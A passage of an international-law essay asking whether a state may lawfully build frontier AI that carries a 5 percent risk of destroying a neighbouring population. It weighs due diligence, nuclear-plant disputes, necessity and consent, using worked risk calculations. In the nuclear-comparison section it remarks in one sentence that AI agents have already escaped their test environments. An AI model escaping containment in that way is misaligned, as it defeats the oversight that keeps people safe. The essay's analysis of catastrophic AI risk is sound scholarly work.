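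In the main reply, William Nordhaus, another climate economist, showed that the theorem holds only in the special case where the tail is fat enough and people regard ruin as infinitely bad. People evidently don't regard their own deaths that way, since they cross roads and drive cars for quite small benefits.

Jones's model avoids the infinite result because it sets death at zero, so nobody can lose more than the 6 units their life is worth. Nordhaus's reply therefore rescues the two-state calculation, but it doesn't make the 5 percent any more reliable. Suppose State A's engineers are 90 percent confident that the risk is 0.5 percent, but think there is a 10 percent chance that their methods are wrong and the risk is 30 percent. The average is

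0.9 × 0.5% + 0.1 × 30% = 3.45%

The engineers' best guess is about a third of State B's break-even risk, but the average is more than twice the break-even level. Most of that average comes from the possibility that the engineers have misunderstood the system. Lashkari also considers planning for the worst plausible probability instead of the average. State B would then use 30 percent, which is more than even State A should accept under logarithmic utility.

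Nordhaus's reply also leaves open how large the finite loss should be. Besides their own lives, State B's people may care about their descendants or the survival of their language and country. If they considered extinction twice as bad as losing their own lives, their break-even risk would fall to about 0.8 percent.

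## Whether economic benefits can lawfully justify catastrophic risk abroad

Without compensation, the project leaves State B worse off, but that alone does not make it unlawful. International law probably does not allow a government to expose another country's whole population to a 5 percent chance of death for the sake of economic growth, but no court has decided the question. State A has a respectable case, and State B's case depends at several points on inference from rules written for smaller dangers.

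### The case for State A

State A would first argue that the Prevention Articles cover ultra-hazardous activities and treat them as lawful in principle. One of the International Law Commission's examples is a weapons stockpile. Storing explosives carries "an inherent risk of disastrous misadventure" even if no one ever fires them. State A could then argue that if State B has to tolerate an ammunition depot across the border, it should also have to tolerate an AI laboratory.

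This premise is sound but incomplete. The Commission also remarked that ultra-hazardous activities are "mostly the subject of special regulation", and mentioned nuclear energy and outer space. It could assume that dedicated treaties would deal with the worst dangers, but frontier AI has no such treaty.

State A's second premise is that its neighbors have no veto. An earlier draft, in the International Law Commission's *Report of the Working Group on International Liability for Injurious Consequences* (1996), allowed a State of origin to proceed "at its own risk" if consultations failed. The final text omits the phrase but keeps the idea, since the affected State can still bring legal claims if the project goes ahead. That is reasonable for a dam, but if State A's AI project kills everyone in State B, nobody there will be left to bring a claim, so State B bears most of the risk.

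The third premise is that benefits count, because factor (b) in Article 10 mentions them. Benefits count in the consultations, but the reading that they could excuse the harm itself has the weakest support in the Articles.

State A's best premise is the last one. If it has taken every appropriate measure, it has met the standard of due diligence, even though some danger remains. This may be correct, but it doesn't depend on the tenfold rise in incomes, so State A would do better to base its defense on the precautions it has taken than on the expected income gains.

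### Nuclear plants near borders

State A could add that governments have built nuclear plants near their neighbors for decades, usually without asking permission. Such practice can shape customary law.

In 2001 Britain authorized a plant at Sellafield, on the Irish Sea, to make reactor fuel from mixed oxides of plutonium and uranium, known as MOX. Ireland feared radioactive discharges and accidents, and asked the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea to suspend the authorization. The tribunal declined because it did not think the situation was urgent enough to require suspension in the short time before an arbitral tribunal could take over the *MOX Plant* case. But it ordered the two governments to exchange information about the risks, monitor them and devise measures to prevent pollution.

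The plant's benefits were also in dispute. European law required Britain to decide whether they outweighed the possible harm to health from radiation. Ireland sought figures that Britain had removed from two consultants' reports on the plant's finances, but a separate arbitral tribunal rejected its claim in 2003. The main case ended without a ruling on the plant because the European Court of Justice held in 2006 that Ireland should have kept the dispute within the EU's own courts. In 2011 Britain announced the closure of the plant, which had made only a small fraction of the fuel its designers intended.

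State A can infer from this that a project may continue while the neighbors argue about it, and State B can infer that a government's forecast of its own benefits may be badly wrong and that the neighboring state may never get to examine the figures.

Belarus's nuclear plant at Ostrovets is about 20 kilometers from Lithuania and 50 from its capital, Vilnius. Lithuania complained under the Espoo Convention, a treaty on assessing environmental effects across borders. In 2019 the convention's members endorsed a finding that Belarus had violated the treaty by failing to explain properly why it chose that site over the alternatives. They did not tell Belarus to abandon the plant, which started generating electricity in November 2020. Lithuania stopped importing power from Belarus and bought iodine tablets for people living within reach of an accident. Lithuania had run its own reactors, of the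 same basic type as Chernobyl's, until 2009, beside a lake it shares with Belarus.

These disputes support State A's claim that neighbors have no veto. They don't prove that neighbors accept the danger as lawful, since Ireland and Lithuania protested for years. Sweden closed its two reactors at Barsebäck, across the water from Copenhagen, in 1999 and 2005 after long Danish opposition. At the International Law Commission, Raul Goco asked what the Philippines could do about Taiwan's reactors, and even whether it should issue warnings when the wind blew a certain way. He got no reply, according to the Commission's record, and Pemmaraju's closing remarks dealt only with other members' points.

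Reactors also differ from State A's project in ways that weaken the comparison. The first is that engineers have an accident record. The world's commercial reactors have run for roughly 20,000 reactor-years in total, and five of them have had a severe core meltdown: one at Three Mile Island, one at Chernobyl and three at Fukushima. That is about one for every 4,000 years of operation. At that rate, a reactor that runs for 60 years has about a 1.5 percent chance of a meltdown:

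60 ÷ 4,000 = 0.015

State A could fairly say that this is not so far below 5 percent. But a meltdown does much less harm than the destruction of a country. At Three Mile Island, a containment building held nearly all the dangerous material. Chernobyl had no such building, and the accident there may eventually kill thousands of people, but it did not threaten the existence of any neighboring state. Nobody has built comparable containment for frontier AI, and agents have already escaped from their test environments.

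Nuclear states have also accepted liability treaties. The Paris Convention of 1960 and the Vienna Convention of 1963 make a plant's operator liable without proof of fault and require it to have insurance or other financial cover. The system has large gaps. The Soviet Union belonged to neither treaty when Chernobyl exploded, and it paid other countries nothing. Still, the treaties give many neighboring states something in return for the risk, and the neighbors of states that develop AI have no equivalent. Nuclear practice therefore helps State A defend exposing State B to a danger it could survive, but has little bearing on a danger it could not.

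### The case for State B

State B's argument starts from the rule, stated in the International Law Commission's commentary on Article 3, that the duty of care grows with "the degree of inadmissible harm". The Commission did not explain "inadmissible" there, but the word suggests that there are harms a neighbor need not put up with, and the death of a whole population must be one of them if anything is.

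However, a higher standard of care does not by itself forbid a project. State A might meet the highest conceivable standard and still be left with a 5 percent risk. State B then has to show that refusing permission is one of the "appropriate measures" Article 3 requires.

The simplest version of this argument would rule out dams as well as AI systems, and the Commission obviously expected governments to go on building dams. The argument is that State A may settle for minimizing a risk only if it can't prevent the harm altogether, and it can always prevent the harm by not building the system. A government can also prevent a dam from bursting by not building it.

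A narrower version of the argument is more convincing. Article 6 requires government permission for every covered activity, which would have little point if the government could never be obliged to refuse. The Commission also expected the government to respond when an operator breaks the conditions of its permit, by withdrawing the permit if necessary and prohibiting the activity altogether where appropriate. State B can argue that prohibition, as one of the available measures, becomes the appropriate one when the remaining risk is substantial, the harm would be total and no milder measure works. This is an inference from the structure of the Articles, which set no level of remaining danger at which a state must refuse permission.

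The inference is stronger because the worst outcome could not be repaired. International law normally requires a state that commits a wrong to restore what it damaged or pay for it, and the prospect of paying gives governments a reason to be careful. State A will never have to pay for the worst outcome, however careless it was. State B can be protected only before the launch, so a rule that let State A launch first and defend its decision later would not protect State B.

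State B also did not agree to the danger. Australia made a similar complaint in 1973, when it asked the International Court of Justice to stop French nuclear tests in the Pacific, which were sending small amounts of radioactive fallout to Australia. Australia argued that it alone could decide whether its people should face radiation from artificial sources, and that fallout without its consent violated its sovereignty. The Court told France to avoid causing such fallout while the case continued, but it never ruled on Australia's argument because France announced in 1974 that it would stop testing in the atmosphere.

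If State A needed State B's consent for every risk, State B would have the veto that the Commission refused to give it. The law could avoid this and still take consent into account by giving it more weight as the possible harm gets worse. State A would then need consent to risk ending State B's existence as a country, but not to risk ruining a crop there. This approach is reasonable, but no court has adopted it.

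State B might also quote the Court's 1996 opinion on nuclear weapons, which refers to "the fundamental right of every State to survival", but it should do so carefully. The Court cited that right when explaining why it could not say that using nuclear weapons would be illegal in every case, including when a state faces destruction. The right to survival was therefore part of the reason the Court did not find a catastrophic danger clearly unlawful.

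### The right to life

*Confronting Catastrophic Risk*, by the law professors Bryan Druzin, Anatole Boute and Michael Ramsden, argues by another route that states have a duty to regulate AI. It accepts that nobody knows how likely AI is to cause human extinction, and that most experts who warn of the danger don't call it probable. But because the risk is not zero and the harm would be irreversible, the paper applies the precautionary principle. It regards this idea, which underlies Principle 15 of the Rio Declaration, as a general principle of international law, and argues that the right to life then obliges states to act.

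The paper discusses cost-benefit analysis under precaution. An ordinary cost-benefit analysis needs a probability of harm, and the paper assumes there is no agreed one. It instead bases the duty on how large and irreversible the harm would be. On that argument, State A could not escape the duty by promising to make everyone richer.

A court can still consider costs when it decides how much the duty requires. The Rio Declaration's version of the precautionary principle refers to "cost-effective measures". The European Court of Human Rights held in *Osman v. United Kingdom* (1998) that the duty to protect life must not place an impossible or disproportionate burden on the authorities. State A could cite both to resist an extravagant safeguard, but neither makes a government's hope of profit a justification for endangering people.

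The argument is weaker than its conclusion suggests, partly because, as the paper acknowledges, lawyers still debate the exact legal content of the precautionary principle. In 2011 the seabed chamber of the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea saw only a trend toward making precaution part of customary law. State B may not need precaution as a separate principle, since Pemmaraju told the International Law Commission in 2000 that prevention, prior authorization and impact assessment already included it.

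A bigger problem is whether State A owes human rights duties to people in State B. The main treaty is the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights. China has signed but not ratified it. The United States has ratified it but maintains that the treaty protects only people within American territory. The UN committee that monitors the Covenant disagrees, and said in 2018 that a state also owes duties to people abroad whose lives its activities directly and foreseeably affect. But in *Duarte Agostinho v. Portugal and 32 Others* (2024), the European Court of Human Rights refused to extend governments' duties under the European Convention to people in other countries affected by those governments' greenhouse gas emissions. A court that followed that decision could dismiss a claim from State B's people without discussing the 5 percent.

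A state can also meet a duty to regulate a dangerous activity without stopping it. *Öneryıldız v. Turkey* (2004) concerned a methane explosion at a rubbish dump that killed 39 people in the slum below. The European Court of Human Rights held that governments must license, supervise and inspect dangerous activities, and inform the people near them. If State A had done all this, State B could rely much less on the right to life. State B would still have to argue that no government may knowingly leave a whole population with a one in twenty chance of death.

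### The Netherlands' question

If activities with a high probability of disastrous harm are simply unlawful, State B can avoid much of this argument. The Netherlands raised this point in January 2000, in comments collected by the United Nations. The commentary on the draft articles covered a low probability of disastrous harm and a high probability of "other significant harm", but not a high probability of disastrous harm. The Netherlands wondered whether the Commission had omitted such activities because they "would presumably be unlawful", and asked for clarification in both the article and the commentary. It thought Pemmaraju had implied in his first report that they were unlawful, but had not clearly said so.

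The International Law Commission's 1998 draft commentary offered some support for that reading. It called the two kinds of risk "poles". It also said that international law might prohibit an activity because of how it was conducted or "by reason of its prohibited effects". An activity that would almost certainly destroy another country could be prohibited on the second ground. The final commentary drops this passage.

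In July 2000 Pemmaraju proposed new wording for Article 2(a), covering risks "ranging from" a high probability of significant harm to a low probability of disastrous harm. The International Law Commission also recorded his view that the Articles did not apply to illegal activities, whose consequences belonged to the law of state responsibility. But none of the authorities he had surveyed thought that a failure of due diligence made the activity itself illegal. This doesn't answer the Netherlands' question of how to tell whether an activity was illegal.

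The final article removes the word "other" and says that risk "includes" the two kinds. Disastrous harm is also significant, so on a literal reading a high probability of disaster now falls within the definition. According to the final commentary, "includes" indicates a spectrum. The Commission may have intended this as its reply, but the change settles only whether such a risk meets the definition. The articles also apply only to activities that international law does not prohibit.

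In August 2025 the Institute of International Law (2025), an association of eminent international lawyers, adopted a resolution on environmental harm in areas beyond national borders, such as the high seas. The resolution's definition of risk lists the same two combinations and again omits a high probability of disaster.

The likely legal results are these:

| | Significant harm | Disastrous harm |
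|---|---|---|
| Low probability | Outside the Articles if the probability is very low | Covered as ultra-hazardous; the state may proceed if it takes much greater care |
| High probability | Covered; the state must prevent the harm or minimize the risk, and may then proceed | Within the definition of risk; giving permission is probably unlawful |

The last result is a fairly safe inference. A government that permits something likely to wipe out its neighbor can hardly claim to have taken all appropriate measures against it. One comment in the 2000 debate was that due diligence implied that the Articles would not apply to "intentional or reckless conduct", which would surely include knowingly permitting a probable disaster.

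Even so, the two governments would not have to settle the project's legality before they talked. Pemmaraju thought the Articles would apply when states disagreed about whether an activity was prohibited, so State B could call the project illegal and still demand consultations.

The Commission never said where low probability ends and high probability begins. State A would point out that its project will probably be safe. State B would reply that the Commission described the danger of an ultra-hazardous activity as one "rarely expected to materialize", which is an odd description of one chance in twenty. If 20 countries each ran an independent project like State A's, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be about 64 percent:

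1 − 0.95^20 ≈ 0.64

A rule that permitted State A's project would have to permit the other 19 as well. A 5 percent risk seems too high to be treated as leniently as a rare disaster, although a court could reasonably disagree.

### Lives that AI might save abroad

State A may object that all this ignores the people AI will save. Suppose State B has 10 million inhabitants, so that a 5 percent risk means 500,000 expected deaths. If new medicines from the same project would save 600,000 people in State B, State A could claim that the project reduces expected deaths there by 100,000. It could also invoke the precautionary principle in its own favor, because the deaths of patients who waited too long for a cure are also irreversible.

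This is a better reply than an appeal to profits, and State B should take it seriously. A country with a high death rate might sensibly accept a danger that a healthier country would refuse. In 1999 an American company withdrew RotaShield, a vaccine against a virus that causes severe diarrhea, after doctors linked it to a bowel obstruction in roughly one in 10,000 infants. The virus killed few American children but hundreds of thousands of children a year in poorer countries, where the vaccine would probably have prevented far more deaths than it caused.

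But the example also suggests that the country exposed to a risk should decide whether to accept it. A health ministry in a poor country could have compared the two dangers and chosen the vaccine for its own children. It would have been quite different for the United States to give those children the vaccine without asking.

The law also distinguishes causing harm from failing to provide a benefit. State A has a duty not to let its laboratories kill people in State B, but no general duty to cure State B's patients. Similarly, a chemical company that builds a hospital for a village may not poison the village well, even if the hospital saves more people than the poison kills.

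The International Law Commission's 1996 draft treated shared benefits similarly. It listed "the extent to which the affected State shares in the benefit" among the factors for negotiating compensation after harm, but not among those for deciding on precautions. State B's share of the medicines might therefore have reduced what State A owed after a limited accident, but the draft gave it no express role in deciding how careful State A had to be. The working group's text was only a proposal, and under the final Articles the states may consider any relevant factor.

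As with the rise in incomes, State A could count only the medicines that a narrower AI could not have discovered.

### A rival who would build it anyway

State A's government will probably be more persuaded by the argument that if it stops, a rival will build the same system, perhaps with less care, and State B will be no safer. State A could have cited a rule in the 1996 draft to support this, but the final Articles do not include it. The rule required states that took measures against a risk to ensure that the risk was "not simply transferred" from one area to another. A pause that merely moved the project to a more reckless country would transfer the risk in this way.

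The argument can be right, but only under conditions that State A would have to prove. Suppose the rival's project has an 8 percent chance of killing everyone. If State A builds first and the rival then gives up, the risk falls from 8 to 5 percent. If the rival continues, the world faces both projects, and the combined risk is about 12.6 percent, assuming they are independent:

1 − 0.95 × 0.92 = 0.126

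State A's project reduces the overall risk only if the chance that it will stop the rival is greater than about 61 percent:

(12.6 − 8) ÷ (12.6 − 5) ≈ 0.61

If the rival's project is no more dangerous than State A's, State A can't reduce the risk by building first. At best, the risk stays the same, and only if the rival is certain to stop. State A's project may also make the rival hurry, which would raise the 8 percent.

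Courts have been unsympathetic to similar arguments. In its 2007 judgment on Serbia's duty to prevent the Srebrenica genocide, the International Court of Justice held that a state cannot excuse its failure to act by proving that its own efforts would not have been enough, because the combined efforts of several states might have succeeded. The duty to prevent genocide is a different duty, but it is also one of conduct, and the court's reasoning applies easily to two countries that could both slow AI development.

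An Australian court considered a commercial version of the argument in *Gloucester Resources v. Minister for Planning* (2019). A company that wanted to open a coal mine argued that if the court refused approval, customers would get the same coal elsewhere. The judge thought this uncertain, and added that an unacceptable impact does not become acceptable because another project might have the same impact.

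The rival can say the same about State A. If the argument excused both, neither would owe State B anything, and the duty of prevention would disappear just when the danger was greatest. State A should therefore offer the rival a mutual limit before it relies on the rival's behavior. If the rival refuses, State A will have a stronger political case for continuing, and its project may in fact be the less dangerous one. But State B could still insist on every precaution State A can take.

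### Whether State A could plead necessity

If State A has broken its duty, it might admit this and plead necessity under Article 25 of the Commission's articles on state responsibility, a separate 2001 text on what follows when states break the law. The act must be the state's only way to protect an essential interest against "a grave and imminent peril", and it must not seriously impair an essential interest of the other states concerned or of the international community as a whole. A state that contributed to the emergency cannot use the plea.

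The hope of a tenfold rise in incomes does not meet the first condition of necessity, because missing out on extra wealth is not a peril. Even an economic collapse may not be enough. After Argentina's 2001 crisis, foreign investors challenged emergency measures that had cost them money but had not threatened any country. One arbitral tribunal rejected Argentina's plea of necessity in 2005, and another accepted it in 2006 for part of the crisis.

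State A would have a better claim if a pandemic were killing its people and only the new AI could find a treatment in time. It would still have to meet the second condition. It is more sensible to treat a serious risk to a nation's survival as already a serious impairment. If a 5 percent risk impaired nothing unless the disaster happened, as State A might argue, the condition would protect State B only after everyone there was dead. No court has ruled on this, but the Commission's commentary on Article 25 supports this reading, because it requires the interest at stake to outweigh the competing interests on a reasonable assessment.

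A race with another country would not do much to justify the risk either. State A would have to prove that the rival was about to do it grave harm, that building the dangerous system was the only defense, and that State A's own part in the race had not helped create the emergency.

State B might have more use for the plea of necessity. Suppose it makes a component that State A's data centers need, and a trade treaty obliges it to keep selling. State B could stop the sales and argue that its survival outweighed State A's commercial interest. It would still have to show that the danger was imminent and that nothing else would avert it, which Hungary failed to do in *Gabčíkovo-Nagymaros*. Necessity would not permit State B to bomb the data centers.

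### What State A could defend

At a 5 percent risk, State A could defend very little of its conduct. If any feasible measure would substantially reduce the risk, State A must take it, and the wealth it expects from AI does not excuse failing to do so. This follows fairly directly from the duty of prevention, provided the duty covers AI. If no further measure exists, the law is unsettled. State A would emphasize that it had followed every procedure and that no court has ever made a country give up a lawful activity merely because of the risk that remained after every precaution. State B would reply that refusing permission was the one appropriate measure State A had not taken. State B has the better argument because the harm would be total and irreparable, but that is a judgment about what a court should decide.

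State A could probably go ahead if it could prove that the risk was one in a million. A case about the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator under the border between France and Switzerland, is a partial precedent. Some critics feared that the collider would create a black hole and destroy the Earth. A German citizen asked Germany's Federal Constitutional Court to make the government act against the experiments, and in 2010 the court refused to take the complaint. It held that she had to explain plausibly how the damage could happen, however great the damage she feared. The physicists also had strong evidence of safety, since cosmic rays have been causing more energetic collisions in nature for billions of years.

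Even a tiny chance of killing everyone can mean many expected deaths. In 2004 the physicist Adrian Kent examined a study that had put the chance of a collider catastrophe below one in 50 million. He noted that, with six billion people alive, this limit still allowed up to 120 expected deaths. A one in a million chance of killing today's eight billion people would mean 8,000 expected deaths.

State A would therefore still have to assess the project, notify and consult the affected States, and take any reasonable precaution that remained. Its main difficulty would still be proving its risk estimate, because there is no natural record spanning billions of years from which to judge the safety of frontier AI systems. If the estimate rested only on the confidence of State A's own engineers, State B could reasonably treat the true risk as unknown.

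State B's consent would change State A's legal position most. Under Article 20 of the articles on state responsibility, an act is not wrongful toward a state that validly consented to it, as long as the act stays within the terms of that consent. State B might accept a 5 percent risk in return for money, medicines and a place among the inspectors. State A could then defend the project against a later complaint from State B, unless State A had hidden the test results or launched a more dangerous model than it had described.

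It is less clear that a government can accept such a danger for its whole population. State B has its own duty to protect its people's lives, and its people could accuse it of breaking that duty even if State A had broken no duty toward State B. A government may also agree too easily. In 1950, without consulting his cabinet, Australia's prime minister, Robert Menzies, accepted a British request to test nuclear weapons in Australia, and the tests later contaminated land belonging to Aboriginal people. A referendum or a vote in parliament would make State B's consent more credible, although international law does not clearly require either. Since State B can consent only for itself, State A would still owe the full duty of prevention to every affected State that had not agreed.
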